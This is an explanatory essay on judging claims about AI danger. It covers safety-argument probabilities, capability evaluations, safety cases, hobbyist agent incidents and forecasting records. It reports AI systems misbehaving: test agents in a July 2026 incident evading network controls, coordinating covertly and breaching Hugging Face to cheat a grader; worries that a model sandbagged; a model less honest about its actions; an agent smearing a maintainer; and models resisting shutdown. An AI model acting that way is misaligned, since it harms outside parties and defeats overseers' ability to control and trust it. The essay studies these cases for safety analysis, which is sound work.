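The first product covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it isn't.

Suppose that a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

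The total probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Refining the argument until it gives one in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged. Having independent experts check it until the chance of a flaw fell to one in ten thousand would cut the total by a factor of ten.

The correction also applies to the lowest estimate in the forum debate about FinalState, which gave a homebrew project a 2 in 10 million chance of working. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind that estimate is wrong, and that if it is, the project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. The corrected chance is about 1 in 98,000. With the earlier assumption of a 1 in 10 chance of $1 billion in harm, the expected harm rises from $20 to about $1,020. A $500 isolated computer, which seemed a waste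 of money under the original estimate, is now worth buying if it would prevent about half of that harm.

A confident prediction of doom should be lowered to account for the chance that the argument behind it is unsound. Suppose an argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe, and the risk is 5% if the argument is unsound. If the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, the overall risk is 50%. If it has a 20% chance of being sound, the overall risk is 23%. Both risks are far below 95% but still very large.

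An observer still has to estimate the formula's inputs. People tend to overestimate P(A) for arguments they like, and P(X | not A) is even harder to judge. If an argument for safety fails, that doesn't mean the system is dangerous. FinalState's argument that his program would be safe because it valued familiar things was weak, but an observer who rejects it is left with the estimate they had before hearing it.

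### From a theory to a particular project

A theory of danger has the form "if a system has these properties, expect this problem". An observer can use it to work out what to look for in a design such as the imaginary programmer's project, which has a base model, memory and a self-rewriting module.

| Theory | Condition | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can't reveal the danger | The system plans ahead better than people and recognises tests | It has a planning loop, but the document can't show how well it plans |
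| A small team could build superintelligence cheaply | The project has a new learning algorithm that needs little computing | It doesn't, because it relies on an existing language model |
| Evidence from present systems doesn't carry over | The core of the system works differently from present ones | Mostly it doesn't, so tests of similar agents are relevant |
| A fixed objective invites cheating | The system can affect how its success is measured | It can, if the module is able to edit the code that scores it |

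Byrnes's argument does not apply here, whether or not it is sound, because it concerns a different kind of algorithm. The last row describes a problem the programmer can fix before the first run. The programmer can put the scoring code where the program cannot change it, as Lenat did with part of EURISKO.

The first row remains open because no theory can establish how far ahead this program plans or whether it can recognise a test. Both depend on the base model, the scaffold and how they work together. The programmer could start with short tasks on an isolated computer, where a weak planner's faults would show and a somewhat stronger planner could do little damage. Cohen and colleagues' argument applies only if the program turns out to be much more capable than that, in which case, by their reasoning, good behaviour in the tests would no longer be reassuring.

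## Danger in working systems: evaluations and incidents

Once the imaginary programmer's project runs, observers can measure what the program can do and look at what similar programs have done in use, instead of judging it from the design alone. But testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's security tests broke into another company's systems.

### What a capability evaluation measures

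A *capability evaluation* tests whether a system can do something harmful, regardless of how it usually behaves. A system that usually behaves well can still be dangerous if someone with bad intentions uses it.

Companies use evaluation results to decide on precautions. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the usual rule: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if the safeguards aren't ready. In its main example, X is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about how soon a model will have this ability can still agree on the rule.

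An evaluation has four parts. Suppose the programmer wants to know whether the program could break into other people's computers.

| Part | The programmer's choice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The program breaks into a small firm's server | A likelier harm, such as deleting its owner's files, goes untested |
| Task | Get into 50 practice servers with known faults | The practice servers are much harder or easier than real ones |
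| Elicitation | Good instructions, suitable tools and plenty of time | A careless setup makes a capable program look weak |
| Threshold | Add safeguards if it gets into five or more | Nobody can explain why the number is five |

*Elicitation* means getting a system to perform as well as it can. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that leading companies' policies call for evaluations that elicit a model's full capabilities.

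Thresholds are harder to justify. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High", and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". The company started rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, which looks mainly at the first version of Anthropic's policy, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticized companies for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. The programmer's threshold has this fault too. A program that got into only one of the 50 practice servers would need no extra safeguards, but at the same success rate it would break into about 20 of every 1,000 similar servers on the internet.

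### The argument from inability

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do so. Anthropic expects that a full safety case for one of its models could easily be hundreds of pages long.

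The simplest kind argues that the system is too weak to do the harm:

1. To cause the harm, the system would have to succeed at certain tasks.
2. The testers chose tasks that are no harder than those.
3. They made a serious effort to get the system to succeed, and it failed.
4. The system therefore can't cause the harm, and needs no further safeguard against it.

The second step is easy to get wrong because difficult tests look more rigorous. A program that can't get into a practice server that a beginner could enter in an hour is unlikely to get into a bank, but one that fails to get into a bank may still be able to break into a small firm that hasn't updated its software for years.

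The number of attempts matters too. If a system fails n times in a row, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest success rate that is still plausible:

highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 / n

If a program's true rate of breaking into servers were 3/n, it would fail n times in a row only about 5% of the time. After 50 failures on practice servers, the true rate could therefore still be about 6%. At that rate, someone who aims the program at another 50 servers has a 95% chance of getting into at least one. Testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to lower this upper limit to 0.1%. Software can often retry with almost no effort, so a short run of failures is weak evidence that it will never succeed. The estimate also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the practice servers resemble real ones.

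### When a failure reflects the test

A program may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester set the program up badly. The earlier scaffold experiments showed that the code around a model can change its score on general tasks by many points, and the same is probably true of harmful tasks.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that the program can get into the practice servers. If a capable program would fail a hasty test 60% of the time, a failure lowers the tester's estimate only to 13%. If a capable program would fail a careful test just 5% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to about 1%.

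The record of a failed attempt often shows why the program failed. If it ran out of time, crashed or never received a necessary tool, the failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability. The same is true if its base model refused the request, because a different wording or base model might avoid the refusal. A failure is better evidence of inability if the program handled easier tasks of the same kind, understood what it had to do, and then made mistakes that extra time and better instructions didn't fix. The evidence is stronger still if someone who expected the program to succeed spent days trying to make it work.

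Testers also have to consider *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Transformer reports that OpenAI, in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, said it would probably be unable to catch the model sandbagging covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety-related tasks. His worry isn't proof, and the same documentation contains many results suggesting that Astra is better aligned than earlier models. But OpenAI's admission that it can't rule out sandbagging weakens the inability argument for the most capable models, much as Cohen and colleagues' theory predicts. The argument is still useful for weak models, which would struggle to work out what testers want to measure and to fail convincingly.

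An inability argument also goes out of date. If the programmer switches to a newer base model, the system's earlier failures may no longer be evidence of what it can't do.

### Evaluating a scaffold around someone else's model

Most small projects don't train a model, so the programmer can start with what the base model's developer has published. If the base model can do something harmful, the project probably can too. If the developer found that the model couldn't, the programmer still has to check whether the scaffold changes that result.

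METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers who train models less advanced than the leading ones. It starts with preliminary evaluations that need few resources and has a general capability threshold as well as thresholds for particular hazards. Someone who only writes a scaffold could work in the same order, for example by first running a few short tasks with and without the scaffold. If the scaffold makes no difference, the model developer's evaluations probably still apply. If it makes the model much better at long tasks, the programmer should repeat the evaluations that involve long tasks.

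A scaffold can also make a model more dangerous by leaving out protections. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a test OpenAI built after the July incident, its models became over 100 times less likely to attack the computers around them when they ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions. This is the company's own figure, from one set of security tasks, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere. A hobbyist who writes a new scaffold starts without those protections and may not know that they matter.

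A program's access can matter more to its safety than its ability. Suppose a program runs 200 commands a day, and one in 10,000 would delete something important. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one such deletion is about 45%. If the program works on copies of the files, the same mistakes do little damage. A program that can send email, spend money or use its owner's passwords can do harm with abilities that no evaluator would consider dangerous. The programmer should list everything the program can reach and remove whatever the task doesn't need.

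Kasirzadeh similarly argues that large developers' policies may not account for harms that arise only when a model is part of a larger system or when several models interact. A safety evaluation of the base model alone would miss these harms.

#### Open-weight models

If the programmer reaches the base model through a company's servers, the company can watch for misuse and cut off access. It can't do either with an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its refusals.

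The best open-weight models have generally been weaker than the best closed ones, which gives the public some warning. Once a closed model shows a dangerous ability, people can expect hobbyists to have it after a delay. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown in July, but it did not say how soon.

### Why the law seldom reaches small projects

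Laws on advanced AI mostly apply based on the size of the training run or the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses the models that these two laws cover.

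Writing a scaffold involves no training, so the project falls far below these limits. Even the brain-like system that Byrnes expects would fall below them, because its training run would take 2 × 10²² calculations, which is 1/500 of the European limit and 1/5,000 of the Californian one.

Lawmakers had sensible reasons to base rules on the size of training runs. Very large runs need expensive equipment that officials can find, and only a few companies can afford them. A rule that covered every scaffold would impose paperwork on thousands of harmless projects, and officials would have no time to read it.

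These laws do reach many small projects indirectly, because the developer of a large base model has to assess it. But nobody has to examine what a scaffold adds to the model or what its owner lets it access. Safety-case proposals leave the same gap, since the definition of a developer in *Safety cases for frontier AI* excludes those who build products on someone else's model.

### What hobbyist agents have done

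In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, one of the first popular scaffolds, which let a language model search the web and save files. Within days, an anonymous user had given a copy the goals of destroying humanity and gaining global dominance, named it ChaosGPT, and posted a video of the result. The program searched for information about powerful weapons and published threats on Twitter, but it came nowhere near achieving its goals.

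ChaosGPT shows that someone will give an agent a terrible goal almost as soon as the software is available. It doesn't show that agents develop hostile aims by themselves, because a person chose its goals. Its failure is weak evidence about current agents, which run on much better models.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, became popular in early 2026. It runs on the user's own computer with a base model the user chooses, and it can read messages and run commands. Security researchers soon found malicious add-ons for it and a flaw that could let an attacker take control of a user's copy. In these cases the harm comes from a human attacker, and the agent's broad access increases the damage the attacker can do. Ordinary security work, such as fixing the flaw and limiting access, addresses much of the problem.

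Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, drew attention for posts in which agents seemed to found a religion and discuss hiding their conversations from people. But users could tell their agents what to post. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that the site's database was open to outsiders, who could have changed posts or impersonated agents. They counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. A screenshot of a sinister post was therefore poor evidence that an agent had written it unprompted.

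An incident the next month is harder to dismiss. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. Its anonymous operator later said they had given it a combative personality but had not told it to write the post. Outsiders can't fully check that account. If it is true, a hobbyist's agent tried to damage a stranger's reputation without being asked. It needed a blog and permission to post, but no unusual ability.

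Anyone judging a similar incident should ask who chose the goal, who could have written the text, and whether the harm depended on a security flaw. ChaosGPT's goals were staged, and many of Moltbook's posts may have been too. The OpenClaw flaws created openings for human attackers. The matplotlib case is the only one in which an agent seems to have started the harm, and the evidence for that comes partly from an anonymous person's account.

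### The July 2026 break-in

The best-documented incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full abilities, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

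Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

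#### Why the agents did it

OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and some turned to riskier methods as they worked longer.

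Most of them already had the answers they needed. After reading public material about the test, they concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

The agents were also supposed to work separately, but many found ways to exchange messages and divide the work. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. In one case, an agent noted that an action was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give.

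No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that harming it was their goal. Like EURISKO's rule H59, they pursued a score in a way their makers hadn't intended. But because they could reach the internet, they could damage other systems, while H59 could damage only the program it belonged to.

#### Lessons for testing

A safety test is most informative when the system performs at its best, which often means removing safeguards and giving it powerful tools. Those choices also make an accident more likely and more serious. OpenAI isolated its agents but relied too much on that isolation. On these tests, it did not run its monitors, which read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

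OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, because the agents wrote down much of what they were doing and made no consistent effort to hide it. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so this is an easier test than catching something new.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, and staff repaired it and restarted the tests without understanding what had happened.

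The incident also shows a weakness in inability arguments. Agents that failed their assigned tasks took part in a successful attack on a real company. A tester who looked only at the failures would have underestimated the agents, partly because some of the tasks may have no solution and because the agents achieved more together than one could alone. An inability argument about a single agent doesn't cover a group that can share its work.

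The programmer can learn from this with far less harm. The test computer should have no real passwords and no internet connection. The programmer should check that every task has a solution, set a time limit, and read the logs during and after the test. If the program does something unexpected, the programmer should pause the test until they understand why.

### Safety cases before training

Like someone judging a design-only claim, a laboratory about to train a model can't test the finished system. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest release models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run while smaller runs provided more evidence about how its models behaved, then restarted the large run on 28 August.

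A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. It treated full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of ability can bring surprises.

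#### What earlier models can show

Reinforcement learning usually starts from an existing model, and the developer has records of earlier runs. The guidelines call for analysing those runs. OpenAI's investigation of the July incident shows why this can help. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training had then reinforced this behaviour. Anyone who had measured the trend at the time would have had reason to expect trouble in the security tests.

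Backtesting, also on the list, usually means trying a new safeguard on old records to see whether it would have worked. Suppose a new monitor catches all 20 known incidents from earlier runs. By the rule for repeated failures, it could still miss up to about 15% of similar incidents, and it might miss far more if the new model misbehaves in a new way.

Developers can also use existing models to attack the sealed environment where a new model will train. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends doing this repeatedly with versions saved during frontier training. If those versions can't escape, a slightly better model probably can't either. This inference weakens as the gap between the models grows, so the developer needs to test again during the run.

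Good behaviour carries over less reliably from one model to the next. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more often went ahead without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. A safety case based mainly on the previous model's good results would have been wrong, and OpenAI discovered the problems only by testing the new model.

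#### Who decides

Someone also needs the authority to stop a training run. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines would give a veto to several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. A run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time. These managers all work for the company that wants the model, and thezvi would ideally add the board and technical staff. The post calls the list a big improvement but expresses doubt that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. It also argues that an attempted violation should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is as much evidence about the model as a successful one, and leaving it out would make the model's safety record look better than it is.

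The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

Outside checks remained useful in the meantime. OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them briefly gained limited internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that training resumed on 1 October with tighter controls. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

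#### Proposals for a legal requirement

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed putting similar duties into law, setting out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the principles include mandatory risk assessments when a company begins training a new frontier model and when it begins using one internally. Authorities could block training if a model failed to meet the safety standards for its level of ability.

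Anthropic also delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No version of the new model exists yet, so assessors have less evidence about its risks than OpenAI had for its safety documents. They have to rely on earlier models, smaller experiments and the strength of the surrounding safeguards.

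Amodei believes the right choices can make AI's risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this in his essay more than he argues for it. Requiring an assessment would at least make a company write down its reasons before training, so others could later check them against what happened.

The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, not to the imaginary programmer, but one of its principles would also suit a program that rewrites its own code. Before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days so that people had time to study it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. The programmer could make the program wait after each rewrite, even just for an evening, and run the old tests on the new version before letting it write another.

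## Predictions made in advance

A safety assessment written before training is a prediction. Anyone who makes a claim of progress or danger about a system that exists only as a design can also make a prediction, with almost no effort.

### Making a claim testable

If the imaginary programmer writes that the program "gets smarter the longer it runs", nobody can refute the claim, because the programmer can call almost any change smarter. To make it testable, the programmer has to name a task, a threshold, a date and a judge, and say which results would count against the claim. A worried reader who writes that the program "could get out of control" should give the same details.

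| | Claim of progress | Claim of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Vague version | The program gets smarter the longer it runs | The program could get out of control |
| Task | Solve 100 new programming problems after running for 30 days | Do 100 long tasks on an isolated computer, with a clear instruction that a stop command overrides the task |
| Threshold | Solves at least 70, and at least 20 more than a fresh copy | Blocks or evades the stop command in at least 5 runs |
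| Date | 31 March | 31 March |
| Judge | A stranger who writes the problems and scores both copies | A security researcher who reads the logs |
| Counts against it | Fewer than 70, a lead of less than 20, or no test by the date | Four runs or fewer |

The progress test compares two copies that use the same base model, because base models improve so quickly that a threshold alone can be too easy to reach. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A programmer who had predicted a score of 60% could have reached it just by switching to a newer model.

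### How far a hit or a miss should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, so a reader who gives the claim a 1% chance starts at 1 to 99:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result | claim true) ÷ P(result | claim false)

Suppose a program that really does improve as it runs would pass the programmer's test 80% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 5% of the time. A hit multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the reader's estimate from 1% to 14%. A miss lowers it to 0.2%. Other predictions would move the same reader by very different amounts:

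| Prediction | Chance of a hit if the claim is true | Chance of a hit if it is false | Estimate after a hit | Estimate after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So vague that any result fits | 100% | 100% | 1% | No miss is possible |
| Easy | 99% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Bold | 50% | 0.1% | 83% | 0.5% |

An author who predicts only that AI will get better at programming next year deserves almost no credit for being right, because the prediction would probably come true even if the author's claim were false. That probability matters most here, and authors seldom mention it. Two correct predictions, separate and moderately difficult, would bring the reader's confidence in the claim to 72%. Even then, the evidence would support the claim that the program improves as it runs, not that it is a general intelligence.

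As with experiments, readers need to see the failed predictions as well as the successful ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes its own grade for every forecast it has made. It rates 33 of its 69 forecasts for past years as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

### Scaling laws

Laboratories have one established way to predict a model before they train it. They start with the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the words that actually come next. Developers train several small models, draw a curve through their losses, extend the curve to the planned size, and later compare the forecast with the finished model. The curve is called a *scaling law*, and one common form is:

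loss = a × Cᵇ + c

C is the amount of computing used in training, and b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. The loss can't fall below the constant c, however large C gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose that runs with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing have losses of 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2. If the floor is 1.0, the loss above the floor halves with each hundredfold increase in computing, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. Two more such increases should bring it to 0.05, so the developers would predict a loss of 1.05 for a run 10,000 times as large as their biggest test run.

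OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The company based the forecast on models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and made it shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the computing. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method doesn't cover very hard problems, because small models almost never solve them, which leaves no trend to extend. OpenAI says it registered these forecasts before training ended, but it published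 them together with the results, so outsiders must trust OpenAI that the forecasts came first.

Trends can also reverse. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, models had been getting worse as they grew, and then GPT-4 did well.

To fit a scaling law, developers need smaller working models trained in the same way as the large one. An author with only a diagram has no data points to fit. The imaginary programmer doesn't train a model, so a scaling law can't show whether the scaffold will work.

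### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

A model with a lower loss doesn't always do better at the tasks most people care about. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

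The set-up also affected the results. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in another. The second study used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. The 39% figure comes from one study's tasks and models, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make scores more predictable.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting scores on multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a small model assigns a 30% probability to the right answer and 25%, 25% and 20% to the three wrong ones, so it picks the right answer. A larger model assigns 40% to the right answer but 45% to one of the wrong ones, so it picks the wrong answer even though it assigns the right one a higher probability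 than the small model did.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. The team, based at Apple, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from training compute:

−log(score) = A / Cᵅ

Both A and α depend on the benchmark. If a model scores 50% and ten times as much computing halves the left side, the larger model should score 71%, and another tenfold increase should raise the score to 84%. For multiple-choice tests, the team first adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. It then forecast scores on 12 benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times the computing of those it had used. The forecasts were off by an average of 2 percentage points, and the largest average error on any benchmark was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics.

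These findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least five points above chance, so each skill had already appeared when they started forecasting it. They also forecast less than one order of magnitude ahead. The accuracy of their forecasts therefore doesn't support a prediction that an ability will appear for the first time in a system thousands of times larger.

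Forecasters may also do better without a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned how scores tend to change during training, using the histories of public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

#### What a small project can forecast

A hobbyist who has invented a new way to train models can now cheaply test how loss changes with model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws for loss hold even for models with 4 million parameters, which take less than an hour to train on one graphics processor. Such small models had seemed unreliable mainly because researchers had not tuned them enough. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, it found no usable law, but it found a rough one with 64 combinations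 and an accurate one with 256.

Small models need this effort because good settings for them are rare. Only 7.9% of random settings brought the smallest models close to their best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Trying four random settings on the smallest model gives about a 28% chance of including a good one.

Tuning doesn't make distant forecasts reliable. In the invented example, if the third run had a loss of 1.21 instead of 1.20, the same three-point method would put the floor at about 1.04 and predict a final loss of 1.08 instead of 1.05, so an error of 0.01 in one small run would change the forecast by almost 0.03. The team found the same problem in real data, where curves fitted to different samples of runs agreed near the measured sizes but had very different floors.

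In a comparison of two Transformer designs, one was better at every size the team measured. The curves implied that the other would eventually overtake it if each design had its own floor, but not if they shared one. An author who claims that a design will win only at a size nobody has tried may therefore be relying on a floor that the data can't establish.

### How forecasters of progress have done

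Other forecasts concern the whole field, and forecasters have graded enough of them to compare sceptics with enthusiasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament of 169 specialists and *superforecasters* (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

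The forecasters had expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

Experts again underestimated progress in the institute's later surveys. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

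A reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% meant five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model would do so is higher when several are tested. The forecast was still too low under its own rules, because the final answer can't be below 33%.

#### AI 2027

Enthusiasts have erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. It estimated that the measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that pace, the rapid improvement predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A delay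 of that size leaves most of the scenario untested.

The 65% also depends on how the graders combined their results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, so the graders averaged by category instead. One of the graphs published with the scenario, showing the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, contained an error. Real progress was slightly faster than the forecast from the creators' model but only 66% as fast as the curve on the graph. A judge who holds forecasters to what they published should use the graph.

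In one survey, 421 people, mostly recruited from readers interested in AI, made forecasts about 2025 with mixed accuracy. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was nearly exact for two of five benchmarks. The table compares some of the survey's other forecasts with those of the two groups above.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | Hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
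| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Faulty tests may partly explain the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that more than half of the problems it had audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Even so, the survey's respondents erred in both directions. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

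A reader therefore shouldn't dismiss a claim of progress just because experts think such progress is years away, or accept one because its author correctly predicted that AI would advance quickly. Neither forecasting record shows whether a particular small project works.

### Predictions of danger

The same survey asked about danger, using the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models:

| Possible change during 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
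|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Acting without human control, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | No result |

One way to grade such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. The score for the three completed questions is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3, or about 0.26, while someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to rank anyone, but the forecasters didn't exaggerate the weapons risk.

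The fourth question had no answer because OpenAI, which judged the result and could change the test, removed persuasion from its list of risks.

#### Resisting shutdown

Before most people had used an AI agent, theorists argued that agents would resist shutdown. Byrnes did so in his 2023 critique of LeCun's design, and Cohen and colleagues made a related argument in 2024. *The Shutdown Problem*, a philosophy paper, argues this more formally. Its three theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this hinders their other goals.

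Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, later built a test in which some models resisted shutdown, which seemed to confirm the prediction. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind researchers then studied the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model in the same test. They found that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they told it explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, it no longer resisted.

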